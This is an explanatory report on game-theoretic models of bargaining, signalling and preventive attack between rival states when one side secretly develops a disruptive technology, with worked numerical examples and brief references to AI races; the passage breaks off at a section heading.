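# Signalling and deterrence when one side privately holds a disruptive technology

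## The situation, the players and the basic terms

In the situation this report examines, one of two international rivals has, or may soon have, a technology that could decide a war between them, and it knows far more about that technology than the other side does. The other side must choose whether to attack before the technology takes effect or live with it. The side with the technology must choose what to show, what to hide and what to promise. Political scientists and economists have worked on parts of this problem since the early nuclear age, largely with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The problem has returned in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that very rapid progress in AI could give one state a decisive advantage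 over its rivals, and that this prospect could itself set off an arms race.

### A secret programme and a worried neighbour

Suppose a state is secretly building a weapon that, if it works, would let it win almost any war against its neighbour. The neighbour has noticed a closed site in the desert and some physicists who have stopped publishing. Its air force could destroy the site this year. By next year the weapon may be ready, or it may turn out that there never was one.

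The state with the programme is the *holder*, even if the programme has failed, because only it knows the programme's status. The neighbour is the *rival*. It can attack or *accommodate*, which means doing anything short of attack, including waiting. The weapon is a *disruptive technology*, a capability large enough to change who would win a conflict. *Private information* is what the holder knows about the weapon and the rival cannot observe. Game theorists call the hidden fact, here "armed" or "unarmed", the holder's *type*.

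The rival can make two mistakes. It can bomb the site of an unarmed holder and start a needless war, or it can wait when the holder is armed, lose its chance to act, and face a much stronger neighbour.

Bombing the site would be a *preventive attack*, meant to stop a future shift in power. A *preemptive attack* is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent. In *Striking First*, a 2006 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Mueller and colleagues give Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt as the model of preemption and its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility as a classic case of prevention. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones. Governments still blur the distinction, as the US National Security Strategy of 2002 did by using "preemption" for both. Mueller and colleagues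 reduce the attacker's decision to how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise strike and how much the attacker gains by striking first. In the desert case, though, the rival may fear the terms that a much stronger neighbour will set, a milder threat than a strike.

The holder wants to *deter* the attack, which means persuading the rival that attacking would leave it worse off than holding back. Deterrence needs both a threat, which makes attacking look worse, and an *assurance*, a promise not to harm the rival if it holds back, which makes holding back look better. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who gave the example of a gunman saying "One more step and I shoot." The threat stops the listener only if he believes that stopping will save him. Cebul and colleagues add that a stronger state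 makes more believable threats but less believable promises. They found this pattern when they surveyed US citizens about an invented dispute with China. Citizens may not respond as a cabinet deciding on war would, but the reasoning does not depend on the survey.

In writing on AI, the extreme of such power is called a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as a position that lets a state get its way in every field of power and that it can hold indefinitely. Patell and Guest stress that nobody knows whether AI could confer one. The state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would be very hard against an enemy with nuclear weapons. A disruptive technology is much weaker, since it need only change the odds.

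### Why there should be a bargain

If two sides can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and avoid the cost of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made the question of why they fight anyway the central puzzle for any account of war between rational states. Such an account has to show what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred, as well as that a state had good reasons to fight.

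Lawsuits pose the same puzzle on a smaller scale. In *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Lin-Greenberg describes a hypothetical case in which one driver sues another for $40,000 and has a 60% chance of winning. A trial would cost each driver $10,000 in expenses. On average, the driver who sues would therefore gain $14,000 from a trial, and the other would lose $34,000. Both would do better with any settlement between those two figures.

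Suppose the holder and its rival dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a stretch of territory, and the winner of a war takes all of it. The holder wins with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the holder and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the rival. The holder prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting. The rival prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.3, and so gives the holder less than 0.7. The holder's shares from 0.5 to 0.7 form the *bargaining range*. In general, if the holder wins with probability *p*, the range runs from *p* minus the holder's cost of war to *p* plus the rival's cost. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

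Fearon needs three assumptions for this. The first is that both sides understand there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. The second is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. The third is that the thing in dispute can be divided. This last assumption looks easiest to attack, since the quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and a throne cannot be split. Fearon grants that indivisible stakes could in principle cause a war but finds the explanation weak, because states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another. That leaves two main causes of war, private information and the inability to make binding promises.

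### How a secret removes the bargain

If the holder's programme then succeeds without the rival's knowledge, the true probability of a holder victory rises to 0.9. War is worth 0.8 to the holder, so it will accept no less. The rival still believes the probability is 0.6 and will concede no more than 0.7. They fight because no division satisfies both.

If the rival had known the truth, both sides would have accepted any settlement that gave the holder between 0.8 and 1. A settlement giving the holder 0.85 would have left the rival with 0.15, whereas the war the rival has chosen is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to it. The holder loses less, since it gets 0.8 from war instead of 0.85.

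Something close to this happened in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100%. Fearon attributes much of this gap to what only Japan knew: its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders understood better than almost any European government how a decade of reform had improved their relatively untested army. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria during the negotiations of 1903, and Japan went to war.

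Japan did not tell Russia how strong it was because Russia would have had no reason to believe the claim. Explaining how Japan planned to win would also have helped Russia prevent a Japanese victory.

The rival's disbelief follows from the holder's incentives. If the rival conceded more to any holder that called itself armed, an unarmed holder would make the same claim, since doing so carries no penalty and brings a larger share. The rival can work this out, so it ignores the claim. Fearon proved a version of this for a game in which the side with the secret speaks first and the other side then makes a demand. Unless the demanding side chooses at random, it makes the same demand whatever it has heard, and the risk of war is the same as if the first side had said nothing.

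### Pooling and separating

An outcome is an *equilibrium* when neither side could do better by changing only its own actions. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types act alike, so the rival learns nothing from their actions. In a *separating equilibrium*, different types act differently, so the rival learns which type it faces.

In an example with invented figures, an unarmed holder wins a war with probability 0.6 and an armed one with probability 0.9. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, as before, and the holder makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. A rival sure that the holder is unarmed would concede a share of up to 0.7, and a rival sure that it is armed would concede everything. If both types pool, announcing that they are armed and demanding the same share, the rival has only its prior belief to go on. At even odds, it expects the holder to win with probability 0.75 and will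 concede up to 0.85. Both types prefer that to fighting, so there is no war. If the rival sees only one chance in four that the holder is armed, it will concede at most 0.775, which is less than the 0.8 an armed holder can expect from fighting. In this example, pooling keeps the peace only if the rival believes the chance that the holder is armed is at least one in three. Suspicion helps here because it makes the rival concede more, although it may also tempt the rival to strike before the weapon is ready.

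Besides talking, the holder may be able to test the weapon in public. A test lowers an armed holder's payoff by 0.02. An unarmed holder would have to fake the test, which lowers its payoff by 0.4 through equipment and the risk of exposure. Passing for armed would raise its share from 0.7 to 1, a gain of only 0.3, so only armed holders test and the types separate. If a fake lowers the payoff by only 0.1, separation fails. When the holder is equally likely to be armed or unarmed, both types then test and demand 0.85. The unarmed holder is left with 0.75 after the fake, more than the 0.7 it would get by admitting it is unarmed.

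The test is a *signal*, an action from which the rival may infer something about the holder's type. It is a *costly signal* when the rival believes it because some types of sender would not find it worth sending. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) points out that the signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender, while an honest one may give up little or nothing.

Fearon doubted that secrets about strength often cause wars. If they often did, diplomatic records should show leaders concluding that an opponent who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case, although leaders revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight all the time. He suspected that disagreements about strength come more often from people reasoning differently about a complicated question. Such disagreements could arise over AI. Rendall and colleagues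 observe that nobody can count AI as one counts planes or missiles, and that existing measures of what it can do are often inaccurate, so two states might go to war, each believing that its chances are good. Disclosure would resolve a disagreement that rests on secrets, but it would do much less if neither side knows what its own systems are worth in a war.

### War without secrets

The other cause of war can operate even when both sides know everything. A *power shift* is a change over time in each side's chance of winning. It can create a *commitment problem*, the inability to make a promise that one will still want to keep after gaining power. Suppose both sides know that the holder's chance of victory will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year. The holder can promise to keep accepting a share of 0.6, but the rival knows that war will be worth 0.8 to the holder next year, after costs,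 so it cannot rely on the promise. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects to be invaded.

### Three things the rival may not know

The rival in the desert case does not know whether the weapon exists and works. This is a doubt about *capability*, which a test or an honest inspection could settle.

The other side may also wonder whether the holder would fight. A well-armed state can still judge that a particular border is not worth a war. Cebul and colleagues use the word *resolve* for the willingness to stand firm in a given dispute, and a state can falsely claim resolve as easily as it can falsely claim strength. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the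 secretary of state, Jagow, had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising an army is stronger evidence of resolve than a warning, because it brings a risk of war that a state has more reason to avoid if it does not mean to fight.

The other side must also judge what the holder will do once it is dominant. A state that wants to avoid a preventive attack gains by understating how far its aims conflict with the other side's, whereas a state bargaining over territory gains by exaggerating that conflict and how hard it would fight. Yoder shows that growing power makes a rising state's threats more believable, since the state will be readier to fight later on. But it makes friendly conduct less believable, because a state that behaves well while others can restrain it may behave otherwise when they no longer can. Even the holder may not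 know what it will do. Patell and Guest note that leaders change, and that the same leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

One action can therefore resolve one doubt while making another more pressing. A successful test proves that the holder has the weapon, but it doesn't show whether the holder would fight over a given border, and it makes the question of its later intentions more urgent. Inviting foreign inspectors may calm fears about those intentions, but the inspectors may also find that the weapon is years from working, and the holder would then lose the bargaining power it had from keeping that secret.

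Uncertainty can also work in the holder's favour. Patell and Guest consider a case in which the United States is ahead in AI and its adversaries fear for their survival. Those adversaries may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one to destroy them. A government that gave each of these three steps even odds, assuming the steps before it, would put its chance of being destroyed this way at one in eight. Assurances then need only keep that estimate below the level at which an attack seems worthwhile.

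## Why a coming shift in power can make attack rational

That level depends on how much the rival would lose by waiting and how much it would lose by attacking. The calculation is easiest when nothing is secret, so suppose first that the rival knows what the holder is building, when it will be ready and how much it will change the odds of victory. Fearon argued that a rival in this position may still attack. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large and fast the shift has to be to make an attack rational.

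### What the holder can and cannot offer

Powell's argument rests on four premises. The two sides divide a stream of benefits each year, and neither can commit today to a later division. Either side can use force to secure an expected share of the whole stream. Force destroys part of what they are fighting over. Finally, the sides' chances of winning change over time.

The rival is stronger for now, and it will hold back only if peace is worth at least as much to it as war. The holder would gladly concede that much, since war is wasteful and its own position is about to improve. It can give the rival everything there is to divide this year. It can also promise a share of future benefits, but the rival will not believe a promise that leaves the holder with less than it could then get by fighting. The rival therefore attacks if this year's benefits and the largest future share the holder can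 credibly promise are together worth less than the rival could expect from war now.

Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the holder's war value rises from one year to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains once each side has received as much as it could get by fighting.

### A version with numbers

Let the two sides divide a pie worth 1 every year. The *discount factor*, *d*, is the value today of a pie due next year. With *d* = 0.9, an endless stream of yearly pies is worth 1/(1 − *d*) = 10 pies today. The holder's chance of winning a war is *p1* this year and *p2* from next year on. The winner takes every pie from then on, and war costs the rival the equivalent of *c* years of pie. If the rival attacks now, it can expect

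(1 − *p1*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

If it waits, the best it can hope for this year is the whole pie. From next year the holder makes the offers and gives the rival no more than war would then be worth to it. Waiting therefore brings at most

1 + *d*[(1 − *p2*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

The first amount exceeds the second when

*d*·*p2* − *p1* > (1 − *d*)²·*c*.

With *d* = 0.9, *p1* = 0.3 and *c* = 2, attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the rival. If the technology will raise the holder's chance of winning to 0.8, war next year would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 to the rival. Waiting would then bring it at most this year's pie, so it attacks. If the technology will raise the holder's chance only to 0.35, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05 to the rival. A deal is then possible, but the holder has to give up at least 0.95 of this year's pie.

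The tipping point is about 0.356, so a rise of less than six percentage points is enough to cause war. That seems far too small. It is enough because the cost of war hardly affects the rival's choice in this version. The rival bears that cost either way, by fighting now or by accepting terms next year that are no better than a war.

In Powell's own model of preventive war, the rival makes the offers and so keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. War destroys a fraction *k* of all future pies. If both sides are very patient, the rival attacks when the holder's chance of winning will rise by more than *k*/(1 − *k*), which is 25 percentage points for *k* = 0.2. If they are less patient, with *d* = 0.9, the holder's chance would have to rise from 0.3 to more than 0.61. A rise to 0.8 leads to war in both versions, but a rise to 0.4 leads to war only in the first. Powell found a similar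 sensitivity in a model of bargaining over strategic ground such as a mountain pass. The case for attack is therefore solid only if the technology would reverse the odds rather than merely improve them.

### Buying the rival off over time

If the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 is instead spread over ten years, at 0.05 a year, the holder can keep the peace by giving the rival 0.95 of the pie in the first year, 0.90 in the second, and 0.05 less each year until the share reaches 0.50 in the tenth. After that the rival gets nothing, because war is no longer worth anything to it. The present value of these shares is exactly 5, which is what the rival could have gained by attacking at the start. With a sudden jump, the rival's whole loss would fall in a single year, and the holder could offer only that year's pie to make up for it.

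Krainin (2015) showed that a relatively slow but persistent shift can also cause a preventive war, and that the war may come only after some delay. Suppose the rival makes the offers, war destroys 0.2 of all future pies, and the holder's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.55 next year and to 0.8 the year after. Neither step would cause a war by itself, but together they do. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to the rival, while peace can bring it at most 1 this year, 0.9 for next year's pie and about 2.9 for everything after that, or about 4.8 in all.

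A more patient rival is more likely to attack because it gives more weight to the years in which it will be weak. A rival with *d* = 0.9 will accept a rise of ten points a year for five years, but one with *d* = 0.99 will attack. A rival that expects the jump in three years has no reason to attack immediately. It can collect concessions while its odds are still good and attack shortly before they worsen.

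The same reasoning applies to preemption. A side that declines to strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so, and Powell treats this as a shift in power. If war destroys 20 percent of the stakes and both sides are patient, no agreement will hold once striking first instead of second improves a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

### When the shift is uncertain

Suppose the rival no longer knows whether the programme will succeed. In the first version of the model, success would raise the holder's chance of winning to 0.8 and failure would leave it at 0.3. Even if the holder hands over this year's whole pie, the rival should attack when it puts the chance of success above one in nine.

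A simpler rule covers cases in which nobody can specify a yearly pie. Let *q* be the chance that the holder gets the technology and then uses it to inflict a loss *V* on the rival. Let *C* be the cost of an attack, which includes everything the rival would have enjoyed had it kept the peace. An attack that is certain to end the programme replaces an expected loss of *qV* with a certain loss of *C*, so it pays when

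*q* > *C*/*V*.

With *C* = 10 and *V* = 100, the threshold is 0.1. Because *q* combines success with misuse, a rival that is 90% sure the programme will work can still prefer to wait if it sees only a 10% chance that the holder would then use the technology against it, since *q* is then 0.09.

An attack can also fail. If it ends the programme only with probability *s*, the rival still bears *C* in full but removes only a share *s* of the expected loss. Attacking is then worthwhile when *q* > *C*/(*sV*), and with *s* = 0.5 the threshold doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The government that put its chance of being destroyed at one in eight would now wait, although it would have attacked at the lower threshold. Assurances like those Patell and Guest discuss lower *q*, but the holder can also change the other terms, for example by dispersing its sites to reduce *s*.

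The rule is least helpful when the stakes are highest. If the rival thinks its survival is in question and sets *V* at 1,000, the threshold falls to 1%, and no intelligence service can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance. But if the holder can retaliate with nuclear weapons, *C* may be nearly as large as *V*. Once *C* exceeds *sV*, no belief about the programme justifies an attack.

### Attacks that only buy time

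Bombing a laboratory may set a programme back without ending it. If the attack delays the technology by *n* years and the same danger then returns, the rival gains only the difference between a loss of *V* now and the same loss *n* years later. The attack is therefore worthwhile when *q* > *C*/[(1 − *d*ⁿ)*V*].

| Effect of the attack | Threshold for *q* (*C* = 10, *V* = 100, *d* = 0.9) |
|---|---|
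| Certain to end the programme | 0.10 |
| Ends it with probability 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Certain to delay it by five years | 0.24 |
| Certain to delay it by two years | 0.53 |
| Certain to delay it by one year | 1.00, so it never pays |

Repeating the attack every five years doesn't lower the threshold. The rival would suppress the technology permanently, but its losses from attacking indefinitely would have a present value of 24.4, which brings the threshold back to 0.24.

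Events during the delay matter more than the arithmetic. A rival that uses the five years to build a defence or negotiate a settlement gains more than the formula implies. But the attack may convince the holder that it needs the weapon and has a reason to use it. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and the attack delays the weapon by five years. If *q* stays the same, the rival loses 10 now by attacking, plus a postponed expected loss of about 18, which is slightly better than the expected loss of 30 from waiting. If the attack raises *q* to 0.6, the total rises to about 45, which is worse than waiting.

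Powell's model has the same weakness because it assumes that war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting could resolve the commitment problem unless one side destroys the other. A defeated holder that survives may start again, and the rival will then face the same choice.

### Limited attacks

The rival has options between war and waiting. Schram calls one group of them *hassling*, the limited use of force to blunt a power shift while leaving room for a bargain. His standard example is Israel's 2007 air strike on a Syrian reactor. *Hassling* (Schram 2021) presents such operations as a way to prevent a preventive war. In the version of the yearly pie example where the rival makes the offers, suppose a strike would limit the holder's chance of winning to 0.35 instead of 0.8. If the holder also concedes this year's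 pie, the rival does better by striking than by going to war, as long as the strike costs it less than about 1.9 years of pie.

Being good at hassling can still backfire. In the model in Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* (2020), the holder's investment is visible, but only the rival knows exactly how well it can hassle. The holder first chooses how much to invest. The rival then goes to war, hassles or accepts, and unless there is a war, the two sides bargain under the new odds. The holder wants to invest as much as it can without provoking a war, but it has to guess where that limit is.

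In one of Schram's examples, the rival can "hassle" the holder, using limited strikes to reduce its chance of winning. The rival is poor at this with probability 0.2 and good at it with probability 0.8. The holder first invests 0.625, on a scale where each 0.1 adds ten percentage points to its chance of winning before any strikes. This is the most it can invest without a poor hassler choosing war over limited strikes. The rival's publicly known capability then improves, which helps a good hassler much more than a poor one. The holder now finds it worthwhile to invest 0.825, the limit for a good hassler, even though a poor one will go to war. The chance of war rises from 0 to 0.2. By Schram's formulas, both sides end up worse off: the holder's expected payoff falls from 0.395 to 0.24 and the rival's from 0.44 to 0.40.

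The improvement can also fail to help the rival without causing a war. If it makes good and poor hasslers more alike, a good one can no longer gain by passing for a rival that would rather go to war. In Schram's example, the holder raises its investment from 0.625 to 0.7, and the rival responds with strikes whichever type it is. Neither effect arises if the improvement also makes the rival better at full-scale war.

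Schram applies the first mechanism to Iraq, which kept weapons inspectors out after a four-day American bombing campaign in 1998. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike. But he said his main reason for keeping inspectors out was fear of Iran, and Schram concedes that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been less effective at bombing.

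Options short of war also change what the holder can infer from the rival's behaviour. In models that allow only war or peace, a side with greater hidden strength is more likely to fight. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) gives an example in which the reverse holds. A weak rival gets 0.1 from war and 0.05 from hassling, so it fights. A strong rival gets 0.2 from war but 0.3 from hassling, perhaps because it has secret cyberweapons that help it in both, so it hassles. In this example, a holder that took a limited response as a sign of weakness would be mistaken.

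The results are more encouraging when the secret is the holder's aims. In Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There*, the holder decides how far to push its advantage, and the rival can respond with anything from inaction to full-scale war. Having options short of war rules out war in the model, and a holder with compatible aims can show them by pushing less. This is closer to the case of a secret technology than Schram's model is, but it still requires the rival to see how far the holder has pushed, which a hidden programme prevents.

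Two other papers conclude that waste can help keep the peace. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), a rising power keeps up a costly trade barrier because removing it would increase what a declining power could gain by attacking first. *Hassling as Money Burning* applies the idea to minor military operations that might continue even after a larger war. Both sides would like to stop these operations, but while they continue, victory is worth less and there is less reason to fight for it.

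### Evidence for the mechanism

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the theory in a laboratory. In each of two stages, the rising player made an offer, which the declining player could accept or fight. Between the stages, the rising player's odds of winning a fight improved. Preventive wars were rarer when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could commit itself, as Powell's argument implies. They almost disappeared when fighting was very costly, provided the first offer was large enough. Communication and repeated play also made them less likely. Promises that can't be enforced have no effect in Powell's model, so people seem to trust one another somewhat more than the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show whether governments would do the same with their survival at stake.

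The argument is hard to test against history because it depends on what leaders expected their relative power to become, and, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, measures of observed power do not capture that. Powell relies on cases instead. If ignorance of Hitler's aims had caused the war of 1939, Britain should have become more willing to settle as it learned more about them, but it became less willing. A few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East. Uncertainty still affected the timing. On 25 August Hitler ordered the attack on Poland, but he cancelled it within four hours because he had learned that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. The case supports Powell's narrower point that better information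 can bring war closer when it reveals that an opponent's demands are too high to meet.

Powell also describes a motive for attack that requires no shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a war that removed the enemy would end the expense. Suppose the two sides together spend a quarter of each year's pie on arms, and a war would destroy only a fifth of every future pie. If both sides are very patient, at least one of them does better by fighting. President Eisenhower weighed this motive in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He seems to have believed that the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship.

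## Attacking on suspicion: hidden programmes and imperfect intelligence

Eisenhower knew that the Soviet Union was arming, whereas a rival facing a hidden programme may not know whether there is a weapon at all. Powell's model of preventive war omits this problem because the balance of power in it shifts on its own and both sides foresee the shift. But a new weapon appears only if the holder decides to build it, and the holder can keep that decision secret.

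### How secrecy weakens the threat of attack

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a power shift that depends on whether the holder chooses to start a programme. In this model, peace prevails if the rival can see that choice. The rival would attack any programme expected to cause a large and rapid shift, and the holder, knowing this, does not start one. The holder in Powell's model does not have this option, because it cannot stop itself from growing stronger.

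If the rival might not detect the programme, the holder can hope to finish the weapon before anyone can stop it. The rival knows this, so finding no evidence of a programme does not fully reassure it. It may attack without conclusive evidence, and some of those attacks will hit a target that was building nothing.

An example with invented figures, much simpler than Debs and Monteiro's model, shows how this happens. The holder gains 20 if it builds the weapon and escapes attack. If attacked, it loses 50 if it has built the weapon and 30 if it has not. The rival loses 100 if the weapon survives and 40 if it attacks, whether or not there is a weapon to destroy. The rival has no intelligence on whether the holder has built the weapon.

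The holder would build if it expected no attack, but not if it were certain of one, and the rival would have no reason to attack if the holder didn't build. The only equilibrium is therefore in *mixed strategies*, in which each side acts with the probability that leaves the other indifferent. The holder builds 40% of the time, which makes the rival's expected loss from waiting equal to its loss from attacking. The rival attacks half the time, which gives the holder an expected loss of 15 whether it builds or not. The probabilities can represent each side's uncertainty about the other's decision, so leaders don't have to choose at random.

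Six in ten attacks therefore hit a holder that has built nothing. If better bombers reduce what the rival loses by attacking from 40 to 10, it will attack when it sees more than a 10% chance of a weapon, so the holder builds only 10% of the time. But the rival still attacks half the time, because that figure depends on the holder's gains and losses, which have not changed. Nine in ten attacks now hit an innocent holder. Debs and Monteiro reached the same conclusion in their fuller model, where more effective preventive war is more likely to strike a state that is not arming. The rival is still better off, since its expected loss falls from 40 to 10, but the innocent holder suffers from the rival's mistakes.

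Imperfect intelligence can restore deterrence. If the rival detects a programme with probability *s*, never raises a false alarm and attacks only when it detects something, the holder's expected gain from building is 20(1 − *s*) − 50*s*. This is negative once *s* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. The holder then stays unarmed, and the rival has no reason to attack on suspicion alone.

### Waiting for a programme to mature

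A weapons programme can take years, and the rival may know that it exists without knowing how far it has got. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) studies this kind of uncertainty. In its basic case, the rival already has the technology and the state running the programme is trying to acquire it, as the Soviet Union was in the late 1940s. Each year the programme succeeds with some probability, and the rival can attack before the next attempt.

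Let *p1* and *p2* again be the holder's chance of winning a war before and after it succeeds, and let war cost the rival *cR* and the holder *cH* in every later year. If the holder concedes the whole pie in the meantime, the rival should attack once the chance of success in the coming year exceeds

(1 − *d*)(*p1* + *cR*) / [*d*(*p2* − *p1* − *cR* − *cH*)].

With *d* = 0.9, *p1* = 0.3, *p2* = 0.8 and both costs at 0.1, the threshold is about 15%. If the holder's chance of winning rises by no more than the two costs combined, the rival should never attack, even if it is sure the holder is about to succeed.

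As with a power shift whose date is known, the rival does best to wait until the danger is near, but when the date is uncertain it may wait too long. Suppose the rival puts the chance that the holder's programme succeeds at 5% in the first year, 8% in the second, 12% in the third and 20% in the fourth. It will attack at the start of the fourth year, but there is a 23% chance that the holder will have the weapon by then.

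The holder can reduce its risk of being attacked by hiding its progress. A rival that could follow every step would attack just before the last one. A rival that sees nothing has to spread its estimate of the completion date over many years, and perhaps no single year ever looks dangerous enough to justify an attack. Bas and Coe apply this to the first Soviet atomic test, which came in 1949, although American intelligence had thought a test most likely by 1953. They concede that the losses expected from a war or moral objections to starting one could also explain why the United States did not attack, and that their model cannot be used to choose between these explanations.

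Bas and Coe's 2012 model cannot produce an attack on a state with no programme, because the rival knows that the programme exists. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) makes mistaken wars possible by letting the rival misjudge both the state's effort and its progress.

### Intelligence that errs in both directions

Intelligence services sometimes miss weapons programmes and sometimes raise false alarms. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models both errors. The holder secretly decides whether to build a weapon. The rival receives either an alarm or an all-clear, which is correct with probability *α*. The signal carries no information at *α* = 0.5 and is always correct at *α* = 1. The rival then decides whether to attack, and an attack always destroys any weapon the holder has built.

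The table gives the holder's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Holder does not build | *w1*, 1 | *r1*, *r2* |
| Holder builds | 1, 0 | 0, *w2* |

All four symbols are numbers between 0 and 1, with *r1* below *w1* and *r2* below *w2*. The holder's best outcome is to build a weapon and escape attack, and its worst is to build one and lose it. The rival's best outcome is to leave an unarmed holder alone, followed by attacking an armed holder, attacking an unarmed one, and leaving an armed one alone. Because the rival would rather attack by mistake than miss a weapon, it will sometimes attack on thin evidence.

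Take *w1* = 0.5, *r1* = 0.1, *w2* = 0.6 and *r2* = 0.3. The rival gains by attacking when it thinks the chance of a weapon is above

(1 − *r2*)/(1 − *r2* + *w2*) = 0.7/1.3,

or about 54%. This does the same work as the threshold *C*/*V* did earlier. With no intelligence, the rival attacks 83% of the time and the holder builds 54% of the time. Their expected payoffs are 0.46 and 0.17.

Suppose now that the rival's intelligence is right 80% of the time and the holder has no way to prove its innocence. The holder builds only 23% of the time, because the rival will probably notice. The rival never attacks after an all-clear; it attacks after only 69% of alarms, because holders build so rarely that nearly half of all alarms are false. The rival's payoff rises to 0.77 and the holder's to 0.44. Since the holder also gains from being watched more closely, Jelnov and colleagues suggest that it could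 benefit from leaking information to the rival's spies.

The rival becomes much more aggressive when *α* falls below

(1 − *r1*)/(1 − *r1* + *w1*),

which is 0.64 with these figures. It then attacks after every alarm and also after some all-clears. The cut-off is higher when the holder gets little from staying unarmed. Jelnov and colleagues give an example in which *w1* is only 0.15. The cut-off is then about 0.86, so intelligence that is right 80% of the time is not good enough.

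In the same example, a holder that has built nothing can open its facilities to inspectors, but only it knows how much this would harm it. One holder in ten would suffer little harm and opens up. The others would rather suffer an attack than open up, and they build 82% of the time. Because so many of them build, there is still a 53% chance that a holder that stays closed has a weapon after the rival's spies report that it has none. The rival attacks 37.5% of the time after such a report, even when the report is correct.

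Better intelligence can make inspection less attractive to the holder. If the rival's spies are accurate enough, the holder will refuse even an inspection that would do it only modest harm, because it can usually rely on the spies to clear it.

### A holder that can blind the rival

The holder may be able to interfere with the rival's intelligence. In *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2023) remove the option of inspection and give some holders a secret means of turning the rival's signal into noise. They call this means a disruptive technology, but *jammer* is a clearer name because it is separate from the weapon. Only the holder knows whether it has a jammer. The rival assigns probability *β* to the holder having one.

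A holder will use its jammer if it builds, because a random signal gives it an even chance of an all-clear. If it has built nothing, it leaves the jammer off, because accurate intelligence protects it.

For some values of *α* and *β*, there is a *pure equilibrium*, in which neither player chooses at random. The rival attacks after every alarm and never after an all-clear. The holder builds if it has a jammer and stays unarmed if it does not. We can check whether this is an equilibrium one player at a time, using the earlier payoffs with *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5.

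A holder without a jammer gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 by staying unarmed. Building would give it only 0.2, because it would escape attack only when the signal was wrong, so it stays unarmed. In general, staying unarmed requires *α* > (1 − *r1*)/(1 + *w1* − *r1*), which gives the same cut-off of 0.64 as before.

A holder with a jammer gets 0.5 by building, since half the signals will be all-clears, and 0.42 by staying unarmed, so it builds. In general, it builds whenever *α* < (½ − *r1*)/(*w1* − *r1*). With these figures the right-hand side is exactly 1, so the condition holds whenever intelligence is imperfect.

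The rival must also want to follow the signal. This requires *β* to lie between

2(1 − *α*)(1 − *r2*) / [2(1 − *α*)(1 − *r2*) + *w2*]

and

2*α*(1 − *r2*) / [2*α*(1 − *r2*) + *w2*],

which are 0.32 and 0.65 here. If *β* is lower, too many alarms are false for the rival to attack after all of them. If it is higher, the rival can no longer trust an all-clear.

With *β* = 0.5, all of these conditions hold. In 100 such confrontations, the average results are as follows.

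| | Alarm, so the rival attacks | All-clear, so the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 50 holders with a jammer, all armed | 25 | 25 |
| 50 holders without a jammer, all unarmed | 10 | 40 |

The rival attacks 35 times, hitting an innocent holder in 10 of those attacks (29%), and misses half of the weapons. Attacking only after an alarm is still its best policy, because an attack is justified only when the chance of a weapon is above 54%, and that chance is 71% after an alarm and 38% after an all-clear.

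### Why the holder keeps a jammer that can hurt it

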